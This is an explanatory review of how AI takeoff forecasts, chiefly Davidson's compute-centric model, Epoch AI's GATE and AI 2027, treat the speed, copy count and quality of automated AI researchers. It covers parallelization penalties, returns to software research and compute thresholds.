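# How AI takeoff forecasts treat speed, number of copies and quality

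## What speed, copy count and quality mean in a forecast

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems would go from roughly matching people at intellectual work to far surpassing them. Forecasts of its length range from months to many years. The short forecasts mostly depend on a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and produce better AI systems, which then do more research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use the term "software intelligence explosion" for the case where better algorithms, data and training methods keep this loop accelerating on a fixed stock of computer chips.

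The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much research the AI systems can do. They could do more than the people they replace because each system can work faster, a company can run more copies than it could hire people, and each copy can be better at the job. Quantitative forecasts by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, the research group Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project (which wrote the scenario AI 2027) and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research all include some version of these three quantities. The values differ between forecasts, and some forecasts combine two of the quantities, so two forecasts with similar conclusions can rest on different assumptions.

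### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it gets stronger when someone adds members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on these forms, illustrates them with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

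Bostrom held that the three forms suit different tasks but that any of them could, given time, "develop the technology necessary to create any of the others". Wilks (2019) quotes the passage in a lecture and calls it an odd conclusion. Takeoff forecasts depend on a similar claim, that AI researchers that are only fast and numerous can produce better ones within months or a few years.

In a forecast, a copy is one running AI system, and the copy count is how many run at once. Serial speed is how much faster than a person one copy completes steps that must be done in order. Quality is how good one copy's work is at a given speed, usually compared with that of human researchers, such as the median or best employee of an AI company.

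One reason to distinguish speed, copy count and quality is that they depend on different inputs. When AI does part of the research, Whitfill treats research labour as a function of the number of human researchers, the computing power available to run AI systems, which sets their quantity, and the computing power used to train them, which sets their quality. A company that rents more chips can run more copies of its current model almost immediately, but to get better copies it generally has to improve the model. The other reason is that the three do not contribute equally to research.

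### Ten copies against one fast copy

*Superintelligence 5* points out that a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. More of the work in research can be divided among people, but many steps can't start until earlier ones are finished, and people working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts.

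Models represent the loss with a parallelization penalty, an exponent below 1 on the number of workers, usually written λ (lambda). The penalty does not apply to speed, so one copy running ten times as fast advances a project ten times as fast. If λ is 0.5, ten copies at normal speed advance it only about 3.2 times as fast as one copy (10^0.5). A hundred copies give a tenfold speed-up, and a hundredfold speed-up takes ten thousand copies.

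There is little evidence for any particular exponent. Economists call the diminishing returns to adding research inputs "stepping on toes", and *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, cites a meta-analysis that found them to be fairly strong. That literature concerns human research and development across the economy. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 for AI research in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) and say they know of no good evidence for that value.

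Even a constant exponent may overstate how much extra workers help, because it implies that enough of them could make progress arbitrarily fast. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

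A group has a variety of knowledge and approaches that a single fast worker may lack, but copies of one model have less of this variety than a human team does. In *Takeoff Forecast*, the part of AI 2027 on takeoff speed, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) therefore count lack of diversity as a loss when they add up what AI researchers would contribute.

### What the hardware allows

On a given set of chips, speed trades off against copy count. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, along with the stored context of each copy it serves. Many copies can share one reading of the parameters, so running them together is efficient, but each copy then produces tokens more slowly.

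AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* calculates how much faster each copy of a model could run if a company ran fewer copies. Its example uses a model with 10 trillion parameters and 1,000 specialised chips of a kind it forecasts for 2027, each able to read 720 terabytes a second. If the company loads the model onto every chip and uses the remaining memory to run as many copies as fit, each chip serves 440 copies and has to read 16 terabytes per step, in which every copy writes one token. The company gets 440,000 copies, each writing 45 tokens a second. If it instead spreads the model over groups of ten chips and serves only ten copies from each group, each step requires reading 5.3 terabytes, shared among the ten chips. The company then gets 1,000 copies, each writing 1,350 tokens a second.

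So a thirtyfold gain in speed requires a 440-fold cut in copies, and total output of text falls about fifteenfold. Whether the faster arrangement is still better depends on the parallelization penalty, λ. If λ is 0.5, the cut in copies is equivalent to a 21-fold loss of speed, which is less than the thirtyfold gain, so fewer, faster copies are better. If λ is 0.6, the equivalent loss is 39-fold, and more, slower copies are better. The result therefore depends on a small difference in an exponent that nobody has measured well.

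Speed reaches a limit sooner than copy count does. A company with twice the chips can run twice the copies, but spreading one model over more chips eventually stops making it faster because the chips have to wait for data from each other. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a leading company might have a small supply of special chips that can run a smaller number of copies at about 2,000 tokens a second.

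Tokens per second are a poor guide to how soon work gets done, because an agent that writes thirty times faster than a person may still need many more words to reach the same result, or have to wait for a program to run. The relevant measure for research is task speed, which is how much faster a copy finishes a task than a person does. Kokotajlo and Lifland define their milestones by task speed, so a thirtyfold speed means that tasks take a thirtieth of the time. They exchange some copies for higher speed by treating 200,000 copies at about 400 tokens a second as equivalent to 50,000 agents that finish tasks thirty times faster than the best people.

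The gap between the number of copies and the work they do could be far wider at the start. Eth and Davidson consider that the first AI systems able to automate AI research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million of them would then do the work of a few thousand people. A count of copies therefore means little without knowing how much useful work each copy does in an hour.

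AI researchers test ideas by training and running models. The computing power for this, called experiment compute, comes from the same stock of chips that runs the researchers themselves. In AI 2027, a leading company raises the share of its compute used for experiments from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027, while the share used to run AI researchers rises only from 1% to 6%. The reason given is that research labour would by then be abundant and experiment compute scarce. Greater speed also adds to the scarcity. If every researcher works thirty times faster and the chips stay the same, each has a thirtieth as much experiment compute per hour of their own working time. The most disputed question in the field is how much of the gain from faster work this cancels.

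### From research input to software progress

Effective compute connects the work of AI researchers to the progress of AI. It is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so a method that trains an equally good model on half the chips doubles effective compute. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it has recently grown roughly tenfold a year. Developers can use software gains to make a model cheaper to run, which allows more copies, or to make a more capable model, which raises quality. Eth and Davidson cite GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did about what GPT-3.5 had done at lower cost, as an example of the first and GPT-4 as an example of the second.

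The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 5, one week with AI brings as much improvement as five weeks without it. The multiplier is much smaller than the increase in labour that produces it. Davidson and Houlden consider AI that replaces each researcher with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times faster, which is 900 times the labour. In their simple version of the calculation, cognitive work and experiment compute each get an exponent of 0.5, so thinking 30 times faster speeds up software progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many copies adds a smaller factor of 30^0.3, or about 2.8, because the exponent is multiplied by a parallelization penalty of 0.6. Together, the two make software progress about 15 times faster.

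Most of the forecasts share a law of motion for software, that is, an equation for how fast it improves. It comes from semi-endogenous growth theory, a branch of economics in which research drives technology forward but ideas become harder to find. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the wider economy, belongs to the same family. Davidson and Houlden write the law in three lines:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

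R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α)

L = d × S

The symbols mean the following:

- S is the level of AI software, and dS/dt is how much it improves per unit of time.
- R is research input, which combines cognitive labour L and experiment compute C. The model keeps C constant.
- α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour relative to experiment compute.
- λ is the parallelization penalty, which here applies to research input as a whole.
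- β (beta), above 0, is how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.
- a, b, c and d are constants that set the starting pace.

The third line closes the loop. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more cognitive labour.

Dividing the first line by S gives the growth rate of software, a × R^λ / S^β, where R is research input and S^β reflects ideas getting harder to find. Since C is constant and L rises in proportion to S, R^λ grows as S^(λα), and the growth rate varies as S^(λα−β). When software doubles, the extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα) and the extra difficulty divides it by 2^β, so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the last.

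Everything now depends on whether λα is larger than β, and the returns to software research, r, are simply the ratio of the two:

r = λα / β

If r is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the one before. If r is exactly 1, software grows exponentially at a steady rate, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer. Researchers can also look for r in historical data. Growth stays steady only if research input grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research, and software then grows r times as fast as the labour going into it. So r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. *Estimating Idea Production* describes this way of measuring returns, as the growth rate of outputs divided by the growth rate of inputs.

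Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with a toy example in which progress consists of writing papers. One AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two systems. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes 1.5 months and later ones are shorter still. If this continued indefinitely, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Real software must have some limit, and Davidson and Houlden lower r step by step as software approaches it.

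If r is above 1, software progress accelerates, but it may do so quickly or slowly. At the middle of Davidson and Houlden's ranges, λα is 0.3 and β is 0.25, so r is 1.2. Each doubling of software then takes about 97% as long as the last. At that rate, software would have to double twenty times, a millionfold improvement, before the pace of progress doubled.

### Three ways to represent quality

Speed and copy count fit fairly easily into this equation because both are amounts of labour. Quality has no obvious unit, and the forecasts differ mainly in how they deal with this.

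Some models treat quality as a threshold. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's first model and GATE divide research and development into many tasks and assume that AI can take over each task once effective compute reaches a certain level. The modeller has to guess how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. This approach suits the period when people and AI systems share the work. It is less useful afterwards, because a threshold alone doesn't show whether an AI system just manages a task or does it better than anyone alive.

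Davidson and Houlden instead convert quality into an equivalent number of extra copies. If an improvement in capability speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count it as a doubling of software. They treat gains in thinking speed the same way. This lets them apply r to a single scale, but they have to estimate how many extra researchers would match a given improvement in researcher quality, which they admit involves speculative assumptions.

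The AI Futures Project measures quality as research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Its model calculates research effort by multiplying taste by the rate of experimentation. As compute for experiments runs short, more or faster programmers raise that rate by less and less, but a team with better taste learns more from the same experiments.

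In principle, the last two methods could agree. If progress rises with the copy count to the power 0.3, doubling the value of every experiment has the same effect as running about ten times as many copies. But a forecaster who counts that improvement as only a doubling of the copy count will predict that progress speeds up by 23%, while one who uses the multiplier will predict 100%.

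## Davidson's compute-centric model and its count of AI copies

Davidson's first model of takeoff treats quality as a threshold and counts every later improvement as more copies. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives a median estimate of about three years between AI that "could readily automate" 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. The model weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI could readily automate a task if organisations that made it a priority could profitably hand it over within a year, and if there were enough chips to replace everyone who does it.

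The answer comes from the Full Takeoff Model, which simulates AI research, investment and economic growth together. Epoch AI programmed the model and ran the simulations.

### Two thresholds for quality

The model starts from the compute needed to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), Davidson's term for AI that can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. His central guess is 10^36 FLOP (floating-point operations, or steps of arithmetic) using 2020 algorithms. The largest training run in mid-2022 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* states the requirement using 2022 algorithms. Better algorithms reduce the physical compute needed, but the requirement in effective compute stays at 10^36 FLOP.

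Davidson's estimate of the compute needed for training is based on Bio Anchors, a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that draws on comparisons with biological systems and trends in machine learning. Cotra's median for AI that would transform the economy was 10^35 FLOP. Davidson added one order of magnitude because doing every task is harder than transforming the economy.

The second threshold is the effective compute needed for AI that can do 20% of tasks. Davidson puts it four orders of magnitude lower, at 10^32, and calls the difference between the two thresholds the effective FLOP gap. The evidence only loosely constrains the gap, and he considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

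One line of evidence is human brain size. The full *Takeoff speeds report* estimates from several studies that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. If AI models behave similarly, making a model ten times larger would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. That takes about 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. But AI has strengths that people lack, so it could do 20% of tasks long before it can do the rest. A calculator, for example, can multiply seven-digit numbers, which no one with an IQ of 45 can do in their head. Based on his impression of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, Davidson guesses that crossing the gap would take two more improvements as large as the one between them, or about five orders of magnitude.

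A reviewer of the draft objected to this evidence in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The gap is supposed to measure how much harder the hardest task is for AI than the easiest, and progress within one field, such as Go, doesn't measure that. The reviewer also thought that several of the estimates were lower bounds, which Davidson should not have averaged. The published report uses the reviewer's suggested illustration of a landscape of tasks slowly flooded by rising AI ability and gives somewhat more weight to comparisons between fields than within one, but its best guess is still four.

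The model calculates the requirement for every other share of tasks from these two thresholds. With Davidson's values, AI needs about 4 × 10^30 FLOP to do 5% of tasks and 5 × 10^33 to do half. Raising the requirement for 100% of tasks to 10^39 while keeping the requirement for 20% fixed lowers the requirement for 5% to about 3 × 10^29. Investors in the model "wake up" to AI when it can automate 6% of tasks, so assuming that the hardest tasks are harder makes the investment boom arrive sooner. This makes sense only if a wider spread of compute requirements above the 20% mark implies a wider spread below it.

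### How fast the gap closes

The effective compute of the largest training run is software efficiency multiplied by computation per dollar and by dollars spent. Davidson first estimates how fast these would grow if AI never helped with research. Once investors recognize AI's potential, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, slowing to about 0.4 when the largest run uses as big a share of the world's AI chips as it can. At an average of 0.5, closing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years. Delays included in the full simulation raise this to twelve.

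Automation then cuts the twelve years to about five. AI takes over a task in software research, hardware research or the production of goods once a training run is large enough and there are enough chips to replace the people doing it. In the simple version of the model, research input is

I = L^(1−f) × C^f

where L is human labour, C is AI labour and f is the fraction of tasks that AI does. If AI does half the tasks and there is 100 times as much AI labour as human labour, research input is ten times what the people would supply alone.

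In the version that Davidson simulates, AI raises output less, because tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. If AI does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. More copies raise output further, but with Davidson's best guess about these bottlenecks, even an unlimited number can't raise it more than eightfold. The limit is about twofold when AI does 20% of tasks and 64-fold when it does 75%. So until AI can do nearly everything, the number of copies matters much less than the range of tasks they can do.

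Research input improves software through a law of motion like the one in the previous section. Davidson's central estimate of r, the returns to software research, is 1.25, and his range is 0.8 to 5. He started from about 2.5 for image recognition and halved it because researchers can measure progress on image recognition unusually well, and progress towards AGI may be slower. For hardware, he uses an r of about 5, but new chip designs take time to manufacture, while a better algorithm can run on existing chips immediately.

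More effective compute raises the quality of AI research, because the largest training run gets bigger and AI can do more of the tasks. It also raises the copy count, because the same chips can run more copies on each task that AI already does. Since both gains come from the same quantity, the model can't represent a world in which AI needs less compute to run without also getting more capable, or the reverse.

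### Counting the copies

The number of copies is the computing power available to run AI, multiplied by software efficiency and divided by the runtime requirement, which is the computing power needed to match one worker. In his summary, Davidson puts the runtime requirement at 10^16 FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms. He concludes that by the time a developer trains AGI, there will be enough computing power to run about ten trillion copies.

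If the training run of 10^36 FLOP lasts about four months, or 10^7 seconds, it needs chips that perform the equivalent of 10^29 FLOP per second. Dividing by the 10^16 FLOP per second needed to run one copy gives 10^13, or ten trillion, copies. The developer can run them all on the chips it used for training. Davidson counts only tens of thousands of people working on the software of the most advanced AI, so there would be at least a hundred million copies for each of them.

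The number of copies is so large mainly because training AGI is assumed to take so much compute. Davidson also considers a more cautious case, in which AGI takes only 10^32 FLOP to train and the developer uses a tenth of its training chips for software research. That still gives 100 million copies. He assumes that 20,000 people now double software efficiency every two years, which is 40,000 years of work, and that diminishing returns will have made a doubling 100 times harder by the time AGI is trained. A doubling would then take 4 million years of work, which 100 million copies could do in 0.04 years, or about two weeks. Davidson gives about one month, which is somewhat slower than his figures imply.

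But this calculation leaves out the parallelization penalty. In the main model, Davidson's best guess for the exponent λ is about 2/3. The diminishing returns he assumes imply that the human workforce would itself have grown about a hundredfold, to 2 million. The copies would then be 50 times as numerous as the people, but with the penalty they would do research only about 14 times as fast (50^(2/3)) rather than 50 times. The first doubling would take nearly two months instead of two weeks, which is still very fast.

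### Serial speed as extra labour

The model has no separate parameter for serial speed. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Epoch AI's account of the mathematics, the equations for research and production use capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and general productivity. The model accounts for speed earlier, as one part of a correction to the runtime requirement.

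In an appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson starts with a runtime requirement of 10^17 FLOP per second and lists reasons why AI would get more done than a person with the same amount of computation. AI could think up to 1,000 times faster, an estimate he credits to "Paul and Carl" (apparently Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, whom he thanks for their help). He counts this as a tenfold gain. AI also needs no sleep or leisure, which he counts as threefold, and is better motivated, which he counts as twofold. Together these make one copy worth 60 people in research, so the compute needed to match one researcher falls to about 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP per second. For producing goods, he leaves out speed and gets a factor of 6.

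A thousandfold speed-up is worth only tenfold because Davidson assumes that the company pays for it in copies. Suppose its chips can run B copies at normal speed, or B/s copies at s times normal speed. Since the parallelization penalty applies to the number of copies and not to their speed, research input is

(B/s)^λ × s = B^λ × s^(1−λ)

With λ at 2/3 and s at 1,000, the factor s^(1−λ) is 10. Speed is more valuable than extra copies in this model only because parallel work is inefficient. If λ were 1, a thousand copies would be exactly as useful as one copy running a thousand times as fast.

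This has two problems, which work in opposite directions. First, the formula assumes that a thousandfold gain in speed requires only a thousandfold cut in copies, and chips may not allow that. With the trade-off between speed and copies in the AI 2027 hardware example, a λ of 2/3 would make the faster arrangement do less research than the slower one. Second, Davidson builds the tenfold gain into the runtime requirement, where it counts as ten times as many workers, and the research equation then applies the parallelization penalty to those workers too, which reduces the gain to about 4.6-fold.

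Davidson treats quality above the human level even more cautiously. Every copy could be as good as the best one, and he notes that the most productive people earn at least 100 times the world average. But he leaves this factor out for research because, he argues, researchers are already near the top of that range. So once AI can do all the tasks, further progress in the model only adds labour and doesn't make the AI a better researcher. His view that superintelligence would follow AGI within a year is based on the speed of software progress in the model and his judgement of what that progress would bring.

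### Trading copies for quality

Davidson's model lets a developer make up for AI that isn't good enough by running extra copies. A language model often does better if it has longer to work on a problem or can choose among many attempts. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger.

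His example is a training run of 10^34 FLOP, a hundredth of what AGI needs. Completing it in four months takes enough chips to run 100 billion workers at AGI's runtime requirement. If the developer instead uses those chips to give the weaker model far more time to think, it might get the output of only 1 billion AGIs. That is still far more labour than the developer can use in a field of tens of thousands of people, and it has automated research with 1% of the training compute AGI needs.

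Davidson thinks this trade could lower the training requirement for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more, and bring AGI forward by about five years. The draft turned the trade off by default. The reviewer thought developers would clearly make the trade and the model should include it, although the reviewer's own analysis allowed a reduction of at most about three orders of magnitude. The limit on the trade is one of the parameters Davidson tests in the published summary.

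This is the one place in the model where a large copy count directly brings full automation closer. The effect depends on how well extra attempts can replace ability. Picking the best of 100 solutions works for mathematics problems whose answers someone can check, but research has fewer problems of that kind.

### What produces the three years

Davidson had Epoch AI run the model 10,000 times with different parameter values. The median time from 20% to 100% of tasks is 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of runs fall between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median date for full automation is 2043. (*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports slightly different medians, 3.6 years and 2045.) The 2.9-year median is shorter than the five years his best-guess values give, partly because he discarded runs in which AI could already have automated more than 1% of the economy. That lowered the median gap from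 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. The simulations also allow for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

After adjusting for things the model leaves out, Davidson keeps a median of three years but widens the range, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

He also tested which parameters change the length of takeoff most. In order of importance, they are:

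| Parameter | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Training compute for AGI | The quality needed for full automation |
| Effective FLOP gap | How much quality must improve during takeoff |
| Parallelization penalty | How much extra copies are worth |
| Returns to software research | How much software improves with more research |
| How much easier AI research is to automate than other work | The quality needed to speed up AI research |
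| Bottlenecks from tasks AI can't yet do | How much copies help before full automation |
| Limit on trading runtime for training compute | How far copies can make up for quality |

The two most important parameters are about quality, meaning what it takes for AI to do a task at all. Neither serial speed nor the runtime requirement, which sets the number of copies, is on the list. Davidson's reason for the runtime requirement is that lack of training compute nearly always delays automation in the model, while lack of chips to run the copies rarely does. He says his figure of 1.6 million people in AI software research is probably 10 to 100 times too high, but this hardly matters because there would be enough copies to replace them anyway.

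Some of the fastest takeoffs don't depend on the speed, number or quality of AI copies. Most model runs with a takeoff shorter than a year combine a small gap with plenty of room to use a larger share of the world's AI chips in a single training run. A company could then cross much of the gap by spending more, before automated research had much time to help.

The ranking is limited because the code in Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* changes one parameter at a time and keeps the others at their best guesses. The reviewer pointed out that this is misleading if a parameter matters more when the others have different values, and asked for an analysis of how pairs of parameters interact. For example, past data only show the combined effect of the parallelization penalty and the returns to research, so if extra researchers were less useful than Davidson assumes, each unit of useful research must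 have achieved more. Changing the penalty while holding the returns fixed therefore probably overstates the penalty's importance.

Davidson measures takeoff only up to the point where AI can do everything. Copies have most of their effect after that, when no human tasks are left to slow them down, so a ranking based on the time from AGI to superintelligence could look quite different.

### Criticism and later evidence

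The reviewer's broadest objection was that a single scale of effective compute can't represent some kinds of progress. For example, getting a model to reason step by step before it answers changes what the model does as well as how efficiently it does it. The reviewer thought an advance of this kind could bring full automation within a few years. Davidson's model assumes smooth progress, but he himself gives about a 6% chance to a large jump around the human level. He also raises the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year by about ten percentage points, mostly because of possible jumps.

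A more technical objection is that the model multiplies hardware by software, which assumes that an algorithm twice as efficient at one scale is twice as efficient at every scale. The reviewer cited a comparison of two language model designs, the older LSTM and the transformer, in which the transformer's advantage grew with compute. If that trend held from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, the gain from one such advance would be about 150 times larger than the model assumes, and the gain from three would be several million times larger. That is a very long extrapolation from one pair of designs, but even a weaker effect would bring AGI closer.

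Other criticisms suggest slower progress. The model includes no delay between developing an AI system and using it, and the reviewer noted that growth can't keep accelerating without limit unless that delay shrinks towards zero. Davidson replies that delays should be short within AI research, which has no customers to persuade and little regulation. He still lengthens his overall forecast by about 30% to account for delays and for work the model leaves out, such as gathering data. In a review posted with Davidson's encouragement, Kannegieter gives five arguments for later dates than Davidson's.

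The dates now look too late, however. Davidson and Houlden estimated in 2025 that effective compute has been growing about tenfold, or one order of magnitude, a year. That is twice the average number of orders of magnitude a year in Davidson's simple calculation. Starting from 3 × 10^24 FLOP in mid-2022, growth at that rate would reach the threshold for 20% of tasks around the start of 2030 and the threshold for all tasks in early 2034, without any help from automated research. If automation shortens the time between the thresholds by a factor of about 2.5, as it does in the model, the four years become 1.6 and full automation arrives in 2031, compared with 2044 in the published best-guess run. This arithmetic is rough and assumes that spending on training can keep rising at the recent pace.

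The training requirement makes a similar difference. Davidson reran the simulations with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, for readers who thought 10^36 was far too high. The median date for full automation moved from 2043 to late 2033, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. If training runs grew tenfold a year, they would reach 10^31 FLOP around the start of 2029, even without automated research.

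These changes shorten the forecast because AI reaches the required quality with less compute, or because compute grows faster. They don't give AI researchers more speed or more copies for the same compute. A lower training requirement means fewer copies when AGI arrives, since the developer needs fewer chips to train it. With a requirement of 10^31 FLOP, the same calculation gives about 100 million copies on all the training chips, instead of ten trillion. Davidson warns that below about 10^28 FLOP, there might be too few copies to speed up research much at first.

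## Epoch's economic models and the limits on parallel research

In Davidson's model, better AI directly speeds up the research that improves it. Epoch AI's *GATE* keeps his idea of compute thresholds but drops that direct link. Instead, AI raises economic output, and part of the extra output pays for the chips and research that improve AI. Because this feedback loop runs through the whole economy, the speed of takeoff depends on how quickly the economy can invest.

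### From investment to AI workers

*GATE* simulates the world economy from 2025. To maximise people's long-run consumption, an imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and all other capital. The planner also divides the available computation between training AI and running it.

About 30% of the world's stock of AI chips wears out each year. Building chips quickly is expensive because factories and specialised equipment take years to expand. With Epoch's default values, adding chips fast enough to match the existing stock within a year costs about ten times as much per chip as adding them slowly.

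Training compute determines the share of tasks that AI can do. AI starts at 10% of the tasks in the economy, and the share begins to rise when effective training compute reaches about 4 × 10^30 FLOP. Each tenfold increase then adds roughly 15 percentage points, until AI can do every task at about 3 × 10^36 FLOP. Going from 20% of tasks to all of them takes more than five orders of magnitude more compute, compared with four in Davidson's best guess.

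The compute left for running AI becomes labour. Epoch counts it in "digital workers", meaning the number of people who would do the same amount of a task. For each task, the number of digital workers is

N = K / R

where K is the computation per year that the planner spends on running AI for that task, and R is the amount needed to match one person. With the default values,

R = max(1, F / T)² × 10^(15 + 9i)

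A task's position, i, runs from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. T is the effective compute of the largest training run, and F is the training compute at which AI can do the task without extra thinking time. A digital worker needs 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest. To get the second number, Epoch took an estimate of the human brain's computation and multiplied it by 10 to 100 because the brain is so efficient.

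The squared term sets how much extra runtime compute is needed to make up for too little training compute, a substitution that Davidson's model also allows. If a task needs ten times as much training compute as the largest run has used, AI can still do it with 100 times the runtime compute. Epoch allows this substitution for up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute.

The trade between training and running computation has a large effect on the number of copies. Suppose the world spends as much computation in a year on running AI as went into its largest training run. With a training run of 3 × 10^36 FLOP, that is enough for about 3 trillion digital workers on the hardest tasks, or nearly 900 for every human worker. AI can also do those tasks after a run of 10^34 FLOP, but each worker then needs 100,000 times as much computation, so the world could run only 100,000 of them. AI could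 therefore become capable of full automation well before there is much AI labour to carry it out.

### How speed, copies and quality enter

*GATE* combines speed and number of copies into one count of digital workers. A copy that works ten times as fast as a person counts as ten workers, and within each task the model adds digital workers to human workers one for one. Ignoring the difference between one fast worker and ten slower ones matters less for producing goods than for research, because many factories can do the same job at once.

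In *GATE*, quality determines whether AI can do a task at all. More training also reduces the compute needed to do hard tasks, so some improvements in quality show up as extra copies. But once AI has enough training to do a task with the minimum compute, further training doesn't help with that task. *GATE* has no equivalent of a researcher who is better than any human.

As in Davidson's model, effective compute determines both how many tasks AI can do and how many copies can do them. Epoch acknowledges that the two don't always increase together. For example, distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, greatly reduces the compute needed to use existing abilities but does little to extend them. Epoch thought too little was known about how the two are related to model them separately.

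*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does treat the automated share of research and the amount of effective compute as separate variables. It shows that, with unlimited compute but some tasks left to people, research capacity can't exceed

L / (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is human labour, f is the share of tasks AI can do and σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The formula assumes that σ is below 1, so that every task remains necessary.

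*GATE* applies the same kind of bottleneck to the labour that produces goods, with a default σ of about 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited copies raise the total labour input only 5.8-fold. At 75% the limit is about 34-fold, and at 90% it is about 345-fold. Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks gives a higher limit of 64-fold at 75%.

Combining everything in effective compute also hides a limit on speed. Epoch cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who found that delays in moving data between chips could severely restrict training runs above roughly 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. Adding more chips wouldn't remove these delays. With the default limit on software gains, the run that automates all tasks without extra thinking time needs at least 3 × 10^32 physical FLOP. Even with as much extra thinking time as the model allows, it needs 10^30, which is within the range where the delays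 may start to matter.

### What changes the growth results

According to Epoch, the main influence on the speed of automation is the FLOP gap, measured here from the point where automation picks up. The training requirement for full automation determines when automation can finish. Epoch allows this requirement to be anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41 effective FLOP, a range so wide that *GATE* is more useful for comparing scenarios than for predicting a date.

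The value of partial automation depends on how strongly tasks bottleneck one another and how easily people can change jobs. The limit of 5.8-fold at 50% automation assumes that everyone moves to the tasks AI can't do. If nobody can move, the limit falls to 2.9-fold. Epoch nevertheless finds that this assumption usually has only a modest effect on the path of economic growth.

The remaining influences mostly concern investment, including how much the planner values future consumption, how expensive it is to expand chip production and how much research improves hardware and software. The planner normally knows in advance how automation will unfold and accounts for all the benefits of research. Real companies know less and capture only part of the benefits, so Epoch thinks its standard simulations could be substantially too optimistic. Users can add uncertainty about whether automation will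 stall, or make the planner undervalue research spending by a factor of eight.

As AI takes over all tasks in *GATE*, investment can produce labour just as it produces machines, and growth stops accelerating and tends towards a fast but steady rate. This is partly because *GATE* holds general productivity fixed and leaves out AI's effect on research outside hardware and software, to keep the model solvable. Epoch notes that including this effect would often make growth explosive, which is hard to handle in a model where a planner weighs consumption far into the future. Leaving it out may make the economic forecasts too conservative.

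### Why software improves slowly

Two assumptions prevent the rapid software progress found in other takeoff models. First, software research depends on money. Before any limit applies, the growth rate of software efficiency S is

growth rate of S = θ × I^0.14 / S^0.32

where I is annual spending on software research and θ (theta) is a constant. AI labour does not appear. If the economy grows tenfold and spends the same share of its output on software research, software improves only 38% faster (10^0.14). To maintain its pace after software efficiency doubles, the economy has to spend nearly five times as much.

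These returns are much lower than Davidson's, although the evidence is similar. Epoch starts with returns to software research of 1.25 when the input is human labour, the same as Davidson's central estimate. It then assumes that a 1% increase in spending provides only 0.35% more labour, which reduces the returns to 0.44.

The reduction makes sense if companies are competing for a limited supply of human researchers, but much less sense if the money can buy computation for AI researchers, since twice the computation runs twice as many. Replacing the 0.35 with 1 would restore returns of 1.25. Users can raise the exponent on spending, and Epoch suggests that total investment becomes a more suitable input as research relies less on human labour. But under the default settings, the main change in a software intelligence explosion, a huge increase in research labour at little cost, never happens.

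The second assumption is a limit on software efficiency. By default, efficiency can rise at most 10,000-fold from its level at the start of 2025, although the text explaining this parameter gives 100,000. Progress slows as efficiency approaches the limit. At a hundredfold improvement, which is halfway to the limit on a logarithmic scale, the growth rate is half what it would be without the limit.

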